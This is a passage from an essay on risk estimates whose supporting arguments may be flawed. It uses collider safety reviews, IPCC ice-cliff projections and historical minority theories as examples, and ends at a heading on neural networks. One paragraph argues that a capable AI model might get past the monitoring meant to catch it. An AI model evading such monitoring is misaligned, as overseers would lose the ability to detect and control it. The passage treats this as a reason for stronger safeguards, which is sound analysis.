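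The first version of the Brookhaven review had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how they might have gone wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. But if the risk from RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is strong evidence against a large risk but weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. (The same note corrects a mistake of Kent's own. For more than a decade, the paper had given one of the Brookhaven limits as twice its real value.)

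### Adding the chance of a mistake

Kent's calculation of expected deaths took the limits at face value. Ord and colleagues asked what happens to a risk estimate if the argument behind it might be unsound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report can provide only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. People who have to decide whether to run the machine need P(X):

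P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|¬A)·P(¬A)

Here ¬A means that the argument is flawed. The sum works like averaging over two theories, with "sound" and "flawed" in their place.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues give the argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds almost exactly 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed, so calculating the risk in the other case more precisely would make no practical difference.

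Retraction rates give some evidence of how often scientific papers are flawed. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the rate of serious errors could be higher still. However, few biomedical papers are checked as carefully as a report on whether a collider could destroy the planet, and Ord and colleagues accept that physics may be less prone to error.

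They divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory is the general science behind it, the model applies that science to the case in question, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. If T, M and C mean that the theory and model are adequate and the calculation is correct, then:

P(A) = P(T)·P(M|T)·P(C)

Calculation errors can be very simple. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. The strangelet argument by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to measure.

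The paper's example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in the Pacific in 1954. The designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics involved, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed a crew member. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew how much was at stake, so expertise and high stakes don't guarantee a good model.

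As an example of a failure of theory, Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin, who used the flow of heat out of the Earth to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the planet. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times Kelvin's highest estimate. A wider allowance for errors in the temperature measurements would not have helped much, because the theory itself left out radioactive heating. Averaging over known theories has the same weakness, because it gives no weight to a process that nobody has thought of. P(¬A) includes that possibility, even though nobody can describe the process.

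Kelvin's case also shows that the three kinds of failure are hard to separate. Leaving out radioactivity would be a modelling mistake today, but in Kelvin's time it was a gap in physics. The type of failure matters little for an overall estimate of P(A). It matters more when deciding how to check an argument, because repeating the arithmetic can catch a wrong unit but not a missing source of heat.

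### A flaw in the Brookhaven case

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a problem with treating survival as evidence of safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that hasn't been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay wiped out the average region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive would be in a region that had escaped and would see a long past without catastrophe. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

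Observer selection bias most weakens the 2 × 10⁻³⁶ limit on vacuum decay, because nobody could have survived a nearby decay to observe it. The evidence from the Moon and distant stars is less affected, because people on Earth could probably have seen the Moon or a star turn into strange matter.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the argument. For strangelets and black holes, they relied on other planets and very old stars, whose destruction would not necessarily have killed observers on Earth. For vacuum decay, they used the Earth's age. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck their region, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. Using the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural collisions would trigger disasters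 at least a thousand times as often as colliders, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found a mistake in Tegmark and Bostrom's repair. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, so the rate can't be inferred from the date of formation. The inference works only for disasters that could also prevent planets from forming, which include vacuum decay but not a passing asteroid or strangelet. Tegmark and Bostrom needed the argument most for vacuum decay, so part of their repair may still be valid.

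Kent's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the Brookhaven review supports a factor of only ten, not a thousand, on sufficiently cautious assumptions. Those assumptions may be unlikely, but nobody had shown that their probability was small compared with 10⁻¹². So the paper in which Tegmark and Bostrom corrected one case of argument failure also contained another.

### Three arguments in a row

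The reasoning about black holes changed even more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017), a legal scholar's account of the debate, records that physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions, which could make gravity much stronger over very short distances. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, which no experiment has detected. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

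The result was Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, which makes three arguments in turn:

1. Microscopic black holes should decay. If colliding particles can form one, quantum mechanics should allow it to turn back into particles, and this should take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
2. If they don't decay, they should keep their electric charge. Most would start out charged, because quarks are. Charged objects slow down quickly in matter, so black holes made by cosmic rays would long ago have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, yet both are still here. A black hole could escape this argument by shedding its charge, but that process depends on much the same quantum principles as decay.
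3. If they are somehow both stable and neutral, they are still harmless. How fast they grow depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

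The two ranges in the third argument overlap, so together they cover every distance. The second argument gets stronger if the first one fails. If some unknown principle prevents black holes from decaying, it probably also prevents them from losing their charge, and then the simple cosmic-ray argument applies.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure and recommend independent arguments as a general remedy. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But suppose they have something in common, so that if the first fails, the second has a 50% chance of failing, and if both fail, the third has a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is then 1 in 400.

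It is hard to judge how independent the LHC arguments are. The third uses astronomical observations unrelated to Hawking radiation, but the same two people wrote all three, and the white dwarf evidence still depends on assumptions about how black holes form and slow down. Kent had made a similar point about RHIC, where the cosmic-ray limits relied partly on the theory they were supposed to support. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) provide a partial outside check in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, which redid the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, using an improved method and adding sources of black holes that earlier studies had left out.

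Repeated checks can all miss the same error. In 2007, one of the LHC's magnet units broke apart in a test. Johnson quotes the director of Fermilab, which built the unit, as saying that the designers and then four engineering reviews had all missed a "very simple balance of forces". If each review had an independent 90% chance of catching the error, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times, so it is much more likely that the reviewers shared a blind spot.

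Safety reviewers may also share an interest in the result. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety review worked in its theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later told a magazine that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the question, but Johnson takes the remark as a sign that the research started from its conclusion. If the reviewers would have declared the LHC safe whatever they found, their declaration has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives outsiders no evidence of safety. Only the parts of the argument that outsiders can check should change anyone's credence. Ord and colleagues suggest having a second team try to prove the experiment dangerous.

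### Can anyone know the risk if the argument fails?

The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Yudkowsky's *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* responds to an early version of the argument, given at a conference, in which the speaker put both the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw at no less than one in a thousand. Yudkowsky had no objection to the general point that the physicists could be wrong, but complained that invented numbers gave the argument false authority and that no further physics paper could answer it, because that paper might be wrong too. A column in Physics World calls probabilities of this kind "fictive" and considers it folly to act on them.

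Ord and colleagues reply that a new, independent argument lowers the chance that every argument is flawed. They are right, and this answers the claim that no paper could help. But their conclusion about the LHC also depends on P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, and the reply doesn't give a value for it. They suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, which, with 6.5 billion people alive, allows a risk of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|¬A) must then be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, yet their own worked example used 0.1%, which is below the limit.

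Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, suggests estimating the missing number by going back to what people would have believed without the failed argument. If a faulty computer model gives a candidate a 99.9999999% chance of winning an election, the fallback is near 50%. If someone has misunderstood how a lottery with a billion players works, the fallback for any one player is still about one in a billion, because the mistake is no more likely to favour that player than any other.

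For a collider, the fallback probability must be far below 50%, since destroying the Earth would take a long chain of specific and unlikely events. It could easily be below 0.1%, but nobody has a good reason to put it as low as one in a billion. Ord and colleagues therefore show that a tiny figure in a safety report is not the actual risk, but not that the LHC was too dangerous to switch on. Even without a number, someone still has to decide whether to run the machine. Yudkowsky admits to feeling this tension. A device with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would be much more alarming than the LHC, but Yudkowsky would not expect to make a million equally confident statements and be wrong only once.

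The LHC has run for years without causing a catastrophe, but this is very weak evidence that the safety argument was right. If the risk had been one in a million, the Earth would still have had a 99.9999% chance of surviving.

Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. The reply that the imagined dangers cancel out works for pencils but is less decisive for colliders, because people have proposed ways that colliders could cause disaster. But Kent notes that basic physics also has a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. Anyone who counts an experiment's remote dangers should also count its remote benefits, though the two may not cancel out.

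Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should believe the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. The combined figure is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the original estimate, so doubt about the method does not restore the report's figure. This reply answers doubts about the formula but is less effective against doubts about the inputs, because if P(X|¬A) is really one in a billion, using the formula correctly leaves the report's estimate almost unchanged.

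### Why AI is mostly a different case

Few estimates of AI risk are close to one in a billion. If an analyst estimates the risk at 5%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed and the risk is 10% if it is, the total rises only to 5.5%. The same doubts about an estimate of one in a million would raise it to about 1%, which is ten thousand times higher. For most published estimates, then, the chance that the argument is flawed matters less than ordinary disagreement about the evidence.

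The chance that an argument is wrong matters a great deal when the argument claims that a harm is practically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith's argument, for example, would largely rule out losing control to superior machines. The risk if their argument is wrong is easier to estimate than it is for colliders, because we can use something like the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers. Someone who is 90% sure that the argument is sound should still put the risk at about 0.5%. To put it at one in a million, they would need to think the argument had at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of being wrong, and very few arguments about the future of a technology deserve that much trust.

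The same applies to a developer's claim that a particular model could not cause a catastrophe. The developer might argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm and that monitoring would catch it if it tried. These arguments are less independent than they look, because if the developer has underestimated the model, it may also be able to get past the monitor. Giddings and Mangano's second argument, by contrast, became stronger if their first one failed. A better backup, such as keeping the model physically disconnected from anything it could damage, would still work if the model were much more capable.

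## Collapsing ice cliffs in official sea-level projections

Climate scientists have handled a contested theory differently from the collider reviewers, by publishing its possible consequences next to their main estimate. The theory, marine ice-cliff instability, holds that once part of the Antarctic coast starts to collapse, the collapse can keep itself going. It contributed to the worst case in the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Most ice-sheet models leave it out. Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice*, say this is because nobody has directly observed the process.

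### How one collapse could cause the next

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock that is far below sea level and slopes downwards inland. Floating ice shelves along the coast hold back the glaciers behind them. DeConto and Pollard (2016), in *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*, modelled what could happen if the shelves disappeared:

1. Meltwater and rain fill the cracks in an ice shelf and force them open until the shelf breaks up, as the Larsen B shelf did in 2002.
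2. The glacier behind it now ends in a bare cliff. Where the ice is more than about 800 metres thick, the cliff stands more than 90 metres above the water.
3. At that height the stress at the cliff face exceeds the strength of ice, so the cliff collapses.
4. The ice further inland is thicker, so the next cliff is taller and collapses too.

The retreat stops only when a new shelf forms or the ice front reaches shallower ground. A related process, marine ice-sheet instability, can occur without cliffs. Thicker ice flows into the sea faster, so a glacier retreating down an inland slope, where the ice is thicker, loses ice at an increasing rate.

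DeConto and Pollard added cliff collapse and cracking by meltwater to their ice-sheet model because earlier models could not reproduce ancient sea levels. During a warm period about 125,000 years ago, ice loss from Antarctica seems to have raised sea level by 3.6 to 7.4 metres. Their old model produced a rise of only about 1 metre, and the new one produced 6 to 7.5 metres.

DeConto and Pollard then used the new model to project future sea levels. With very high emissions, Antarctica alone raised the sea by more than 1 metre by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2500 in the model. The projection for 2100 depended heavily on how much Antarctica was assumed to have raised the sea in the Pliocene, about three million years ago. The average was 105 centimetres if that contribution was 10 to 20 metres, but 64 centimetres if it was 5 to 15 metres. DeConto and Pollard wrote that their rates of ice loss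 "should not be viewed as actual predictions". But a news release, *Sea-level rise could nearly double over earlier estimates in next 100 years* (2016), quotes DeConto as saying that the finding "could spell disaster for many low-lying cities".

### Lower projections and tests on real glaciers

DeConto and Pollard ran their model with only 64 combinations of settings. In *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice cliff instability* (2019), Edwards, Brandon and colleagues built a fast statistical substitute for the model to estimate what many more combinations would produce. Under very high emissions, the median Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 79 centimetres with cliff collapse and 21 centimetres without it. The most likely value with cliff collapse was 45 centimetres.

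They also found that the theory was not needed to explain the past. They compared each version of the model with the two ancient warm periods and with satellite measurements since 1992. Of the versions with cliff collapse, 55% agreed with all three, as did 51% of those without it. If we treat these shares as the probability of the evidence under each theory, the likelihood ratio is 0.55 / 0.51, or about 1.08. A credence of 10% in cliff instability would rise to only 10.7%. This figure is rough because it depends on which settings they tried, but it suggests the match with ancient sea levels was much weaker evidence than it first appeared.

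DeConto and colleagues lowered their own projections in 2021. Morlighem and colleagues give the new figures as about 35 centimetres by 2100 and 9 metres by 2300, again with very high emissions. (They compare the 9 metres with "15 metres by 2300" in the 2016 paper, but that projection was for 2500.)

Morlighem and colleagues tested the theory on Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica. In models of the whole ice sheet, cliff collapse starts at Thwaites and spreads far inland, according to a Scientific American article on the research. The researchers used a newer rule for when ice breaks, which came from a detailed simulation and allows cliffs as high as 135 metres above the water. They removed the floating ice all at once and simulated 100 years with three different ice-sheet models.

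In all three, the front of the glacier hardly moved. Without the shelf, the ice behind the cliff flowed up to 3 kilometres a year faster and thinned by more than 100 metres a year, which lowered the cliff. To expose taller cliffs, the researchers then forced the glacier back into deeper ground for 50 years and removed the shelf again. The retreat soon stopped. Ice would have had to break off 25 times as fast to start a runaway collapse. Thwaites could still shrink drastically over several centuries through marine ice-sheet instability, which the experiment did not rule out.

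Measurements of ice cliffs have since cast doubt on the 135-metre rule. Needell, Walker and Bassis (2025), in *Empirical constraints on ice-cliff calving*, collected 15,015 observations of cliff height in Greenland and Antarctica. The tallest cliff was 128 metres, and very few were near 100. At the four tall-cliffed glaciers with enough repeat measurements, ice broke off cliffs of about 100 metres more than three times as fast as DeConto and Pollard's rule predicts. Under the newer rule, those cliffs should not have been collapsing. But none of the glaciers went into runaway retreat, because the ice thinned and the ice further inland was not much thicker. Needell and colleagues warn that a cliff with much thicker ice behind it might behave differently.

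In *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, Sun and Gudmundsson (2026) applied the 2016 rule in a much more detailed model of the region around Thwaites. They found that results are reliable only if the model divides the ice into pieces smaller than 2 kilometres, whereas DeConto and Pollard had used a 10-kilometre grid. On fast-flowing glaciers, the retreat in the model quickly reversed. In some slow-moving areas, the rule predicted a retreat that should be visible today but isn't.

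The evidence is therefore stronger that tall cliffs collapse quickly but weaker that each collapse leads to another, and the theory depends on both. Gudmundsson and Bassis also worked on the Thwaites paper, so these studies are not fully independent, but they used different methods and none found runaway collapse.

### The IPCC's range and its storyline

Most of these tests came after the IPCC had to decide. *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues), the relevant chapter of the 2021 report, gives a main projection that covers only processes scientists understand well enough to project with at least medium confidence. With very high emissions, the projected sea-level rise is 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 and 1.0 to 1.9 metres by 2150. These are "likely" ranges, which the IPCC defines as having a probability of at least 66%.

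The IPCC left ice-cliff instability out of its main projections and put it in a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", which describes one way events could unfold without assigning it a probability. The storyline also includes marine ice-sheet instability, early loss of ice shelves and faster melting in Greenland. Together, these processes could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. According to the report's summary for policymakers, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 cannot be ruled out. For 2300, Fox-Kemper and colleagues give 1.7 to 6.8 metres without cliff instability and up to 16 metres with it.

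The IPCC explains that the storyline marks the 83rd percentile of the projections that include the poorly understood processes. Even if those processes operate as modelled, there is about a one in six chance that the sea rises further than the storyline describes.

To average over theories, one would treat the likely range as the baseline estimate and the storyline as a high estimate that assumes the contested processes occur. The IPCC published both but not w, the credence needed to combine them.

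### What a sea-wall designer can learn from each method

An engineer designing a sea wall to last until 2100, and assuming very high emissions, could use the likely range to justify allowing for about a metre of sea-level rise. Under the storyline, 2 metres is possible, so the engineer also has good reason to check whether the foundations could carry a taller wall later. But the engineer can't use the storyline to calculate the chance that the wall will be too low.

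Averaging would provide that chance. Edwards and colleagues estimated the Antarctic contribution both with and without cliff collapse, so their figures can be combined using any credence in the theory:

| Credence in cliff instability | Average Antarctic contribution by 2100 | Chance of at least 50 cm | Chance of at least 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 cm | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| 1% | 23 cm | 0.7% | 0.4% |
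| 10% | 28 cm | 7% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 53 cm | 36% | 18% |
| 100% | 83 cm | 71% | 36% |

Suppose the engineer accepts a 5% chance that Antarctica contributes more sea-level rise than the wall allows for. If the engineer gives the theory no credence, the allowance should be 39 centimetres. At 10% credence it rises to 79 centimetres, and at 14% it reaches a metre. The 2021 revision would make these increases smaller, but the engineer could still use the method to choose a height.

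The height depends on a credence in the theory that nobody has measured, and estimating it would mean pooling the judgements of experts who disagree. The weighted average can also mislead. At a credence of 10%, it is 28 centimetres, slightly above the 22 centimetres expected if the theory is false but more than half a metre below the 83 centimetres expected if it is true.

Averaging can also go badly wrong if the conditional estimate is poor. Edwards and colleagues criticise a 2017 study by Le Bars and colleagues, which took DeConto and Pollard's highest set of results, assumed a symmetrical bell curve, and put the chance of at least a metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica at 65%. Edwards and colleagues got 36% from the same model. Someone who saw only a final distribution for total sea level would have struggled to tell how much of it came from one disputed model.

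Averaging over theories would not have made cliff collapse stand out in the IPCC's main range. In the figures from Edwards and colleagues, the middle 68% of outcomes without cliff collapse runs up to 32 centimetres. Giving the theory 10% credence raises that limit only to about 36 centimetres, because most of the added probability lies above it. A report that averages over theories therefore also has to publish the upper tail, or readers will hardly notice the theory.

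### Too easy to ignore, or too prominent?

One criticism of the storyline is that planners can easily ignore it. They can copy a likely range straight into a design standard, but a storyline has no probability, and its "low likelihood" label makes it sound safe to dismiss. Participants in a workshop held by the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme agreed that this label wrongly implies that the IPCC had assessed the probability and found it low (WCRP and IPCC, *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences*, 2026). The IPCC's glossary definition also covers outcomes whose probability is "not well known", but few planners will look that up. The participants proposed the label "high impact potential" instead. The next IPCC report will devote a chapter to these events.

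The opposite criticism is that a doubtful mechanism got too much prominence. Morlighem and colleagues call the high rates of sea-level rise in the IPCC report "speculative" and point out that projections with cliff instability had come from a single ice-sheet model with a simple rule for collapse. McSweeney (2019) recalls in *Studies shed new light on Antarctica’s future contribution to sea level rise* that the 2016 projections had already "grabbed headlines". Including cliff instability in an official report gave it more authority, and the 2021 figures stayed in print while later tests went against the mechanism. However, the storyline also includes other processes, so rejecting cliff instability would lower its figures but not remove the risk from those processes.

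Both criticisms have some merit, and the lack of a stated probability contributes to both problems. It lets a planner who wants a cheap sea wall treat the storyline as impossible, and a campaigner treat it as a forecast. Even a wide range, such as 1% to 20%, would make both readings harder to defend.

### What an AI risk report could copy

An AI risk report could treat a sudden jump in AI ability in much the same way. It could estimate the risk under gradual progress, say that this estimate excludes a jump, and give the risk under a jump next to it. In the invented example of hidden faults, those figures were 0.17% and 10%. Readers who disagree about the probability of a jump could then apply their own credences, and no one would have to redo the whole estimate when new evidence about jumps appeared. The report should also give a range of credences and avoid a label like "low likelihood"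 unless someone has assessed the likelihood.

This layout is less useful for reassuring theories. If analysts give 5% credence to the theory that human thought cannot be computed, it can lower their estimate of AI risk by at most a twentieth. Presenting a separate scenario in which AI never becomes dangerous would make the theory's effect look far larger.

An AI risk report would also lack the well-tested main estimate that the IPCC could put first. Scientists can add up the contributions of warming water, glaciers and ice sheets since 1901 and compare the total with the measured rise. The two agree, which RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, calls an important consistency check. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey had no such check, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. When researchers agree so little on the main estimate, it is hard to say which theories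 should be left out of it.

Researchers can also test ice models against past climates. The test is imperfect because ancient sea levels are uncertain and, as the workshop participants noted, no past period warmed as fast as the present. It hardly favoured either side on cliff instability, but it did show that models without cliff collapse could explain the past, which removed one of the main reasons for believing the theory. Models of AI takeoff can't be tested this way, because machines have never overtaken people.

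The closest substitute is to test theories on smaller events, as Needell and colleagues did with cliffs that are already collapsing. People who expect a sudden jump in AI ability could say in advance how large a jump between one model and the next would support their view, and how many years without one would count against it. This test would be weaker for AI than for ice, because small jumps might be poor evidence of whether a large one is coming. It might also come too late, since the first clear evidence of a large jump could be the jump itself, whereas coastal engineers can watch Thwaites for decades and raise their walls if it starts to collapse.

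## Minority theories that were later accepted or rejected

Scientists still disagree about ice-cliff instability, Orch OR and a sudden jump in AI ability, so nobody can check yet whether a high or a low credence in these theories is wise. Older disputes that are now settled can show which early signs were worth attention, as long as we judge each theory by what people could know at the time.

### Continental drift, ulcers and prions

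In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and similar rock formations continue on the other side of the Atlantic. Fossils of the same land plants and freshwater reptiles are found on continents now separated by an ocean, and ancient glaciers left traces in places that are now tropical.

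Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had later sunk. They also objected that nothing could push a continent through solid ocean floor. Wegener suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also put the speed of drift at about 2.5 metres a year, roughly a hundred times too fast.

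The deciding evidence came from the sea floor. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should carry magnetic stripes in the same pattern on both sides. By 1966 ship surveys had found the matching stripes, and by about 1968, more than 50 years after Wegener's proposal, most geologists accepted that continents move. Satellites now measure the motion directly. In the accepted theory, plate tectonics, continents ride on plates that include the ocean floor, whereas Wegener had them ploughing through it.

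Researchers initially dismissed early evidence for the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. Pathologists had seen curved bacteria in stomachs since 1870 but took them for contaminants, according to *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*. In 1954 an American study of 1,180 stomach samples found no such bacteria, but it used a stain that shows the organism poorly. *Helicobacter pylori Infection* links the study's result to a loss of interest in the bacteria. For about three decades, researchers mostly studied excess acid instead. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* notes that philosophers often cite those decades as an example of science gone wrong.

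In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, two doctors in Perth, found the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in patients with inflamed stomachs and ulcers. Most doctors thought that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid, and any that did might just have settled in tissue that was already damaged. So Marshall and another doctor, Morris, drank the bacteria. Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan (2013), in *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders*, report that this caused gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining) and that the bacteria could then be recovered from the lining.

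Gastritis isn't an ulcer, so treatment trials were the better test. In a trial Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacterium and 21% of those who no longer had it. An American expert panel recommended antibiotics in 1994, about ten years after the main claim, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Doctors now regard the bacterium as a major cause of ulcers, along with aspirin and similar painkillers. A few researchers still disagree. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, from May 2026, argues that the evidence shows only an association. That doesn't easily explain why removing the bacterium stops most ulcers from coming back.

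The prion theory took longer to gain acceptance. Scrapie is a fatal brain disease that spreads between sheep, and every infectious agent known in the 1960s had genes made of DNA or RNA. In 1967 John Stanley Griffith suggested that the scrapie agent was "probably a protein without nucleic acid", as *Human prion diseases and the prion protein* recounts, but in 1973 researchers still attributed the disease to an unusual virus. Stanley Prusiner then found that treatments that destroy DNA and RNA left the agent infectious, while treatments that destroy proteins did not. Prusiner published the case for an infectious protein, or prion, in 1982. According to the theory, a misfolded protein makes normal copies of the same protein misfold.

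Scrapie comes in several strains that keep their character from one animal to the next, which seemed to require an infectious agent with genes. *Viroids, Satellite RNAs and Prions* says that scepticism lasted for many more decades. But the evidence grew steadily. In 1993 researchers showed that mice without the gene for the prion protein don't catch scrapie, and Prusiner won a Nobel Prize in 1997. Some sceptics still wanted someone to make the infectious agent from pure protein, which had seemed impossible, according to *From Prion Diseases to Prion-Like Propagation Mechanisms of Neurodegenerative Diseases*.

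*Modeling PrPSc Generation Through Deformed Templating* describes how a team gave mice the disease in 2004 using laboratory-made protein that contained no DNA or RNA. The evidence was still incomplete, because some synthetic prions were only weakly infectious. *Full restoration of specific infectivity and strain properties*, published in 2019, reported closing this gap, 52 years after Griffith's suggestion. Biologists now accept prions as the cause of scrapie, mad cow disease and several human diseases.

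### N-rays, polywater and cold fusion

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays. Physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity in the previous eight years, so another discovery was plausible. As evidence, Blondlot reported that N-rays made a faint spark or a dimly glowing screen look slightly brighter. More than a hundred scientists, mostly French, reported seeing the effect, but leading physicists in Britain and Germany did not see it.

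In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory. In the dark, he secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays out, but the observers kept reporting the same results. They had been straining to judge tiny changes in brightness and had seen what they expected to see. Few physicists outside Nancy took N-rays seriously after Wood's visit, and nobody does today.

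Research on polywater began in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when Nikolai Fedyakin noticed that water condensing in very thin quartz tubes behaved oddly. Boris Deryagin's laboratory in Moscow reported a thick liquid that froze well below 0 °C and boiled well above 100 °C. Laboratories in Britain and the United States made it too, and in 1969 an American team proposed that the water molecules had joined into a polymer. That year the physicist Frank Donahoe warned in a letter to *Nature* that polywater might grow by converting ordinary water and make the Earth uninhabitable, a possible outcome as serious as those in the collider debate.

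Sceptics suspected that the tubes were dirty, but each held too little liquid to analyse easily. By 1971 Denis Rousseau at Bell Labs had found salts and other impurities in the samples and shown that polywater's infrared spectrum closely matched that of human sweat. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the results, and chemists no longer believe that polywater exists.

Cold fusion was rejected faster. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced room-temperature nuclear fusion at the University of Utah. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to pack the deuterium into a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could supply.

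When cold fusion was reported, physicists objected that deuterium nuclei repel each other too strongly to fuse at room temperature. Fusion that produced even one watt of heat should also have released nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stayed nearby. Most laboratories that repeated the experiment found no extra heat, and cold fusion was discredited within months, as Ball recalls in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*

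Thirty years later, a team funded by Google tried again to produce cold fusion because its members thought scientists might have dismissed it too soon. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), published in *Nature*, reported no evidence of the effect. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* quotes the team as writing that "continued skepticism of cold fusion is justified", though the team wanted more tests before anyone ruled it out entirely.

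Members of that team have since found a real but different effect. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes a small particle accelerator that fires deuterium at a palladium target. Packing more deuterium into the palladium with an electric current raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%. According to Nature Asia, the device produces about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts it uses.

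In July 2026 a second group reported a stranger result. According to Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion, materials matter* (2026), the researchers fired deuterium at palladium and titanium foils at lower and lower energies. Below 2.5 kiloelectronvolts, the fusion rate levelled off when it should have dropped almost to zero, and in some samples it was about 10¹⁸ times the rate expected outside a metal.

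Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* reports that a group led by Konrad Czerski in Poland had already seen a similar plateau. The American team thinks that electrons in the damaged surface of the foil partly cancel the repulsion between nuclei. Czerski thinks that some deuterium in the metal is fusing at ordinary thermal energies, which would be closer to the 1989 claim than most physicists expected. Even after a 10¹⁸-fold increase, the fusion rate is far too low to produce useful energy. Ball considers the Google-funded team vindicated. That seems fair, since they hoped to find new science in palladium, but the result doesn't vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, whose claim was about heat.

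### Neural networks and the bet on scale

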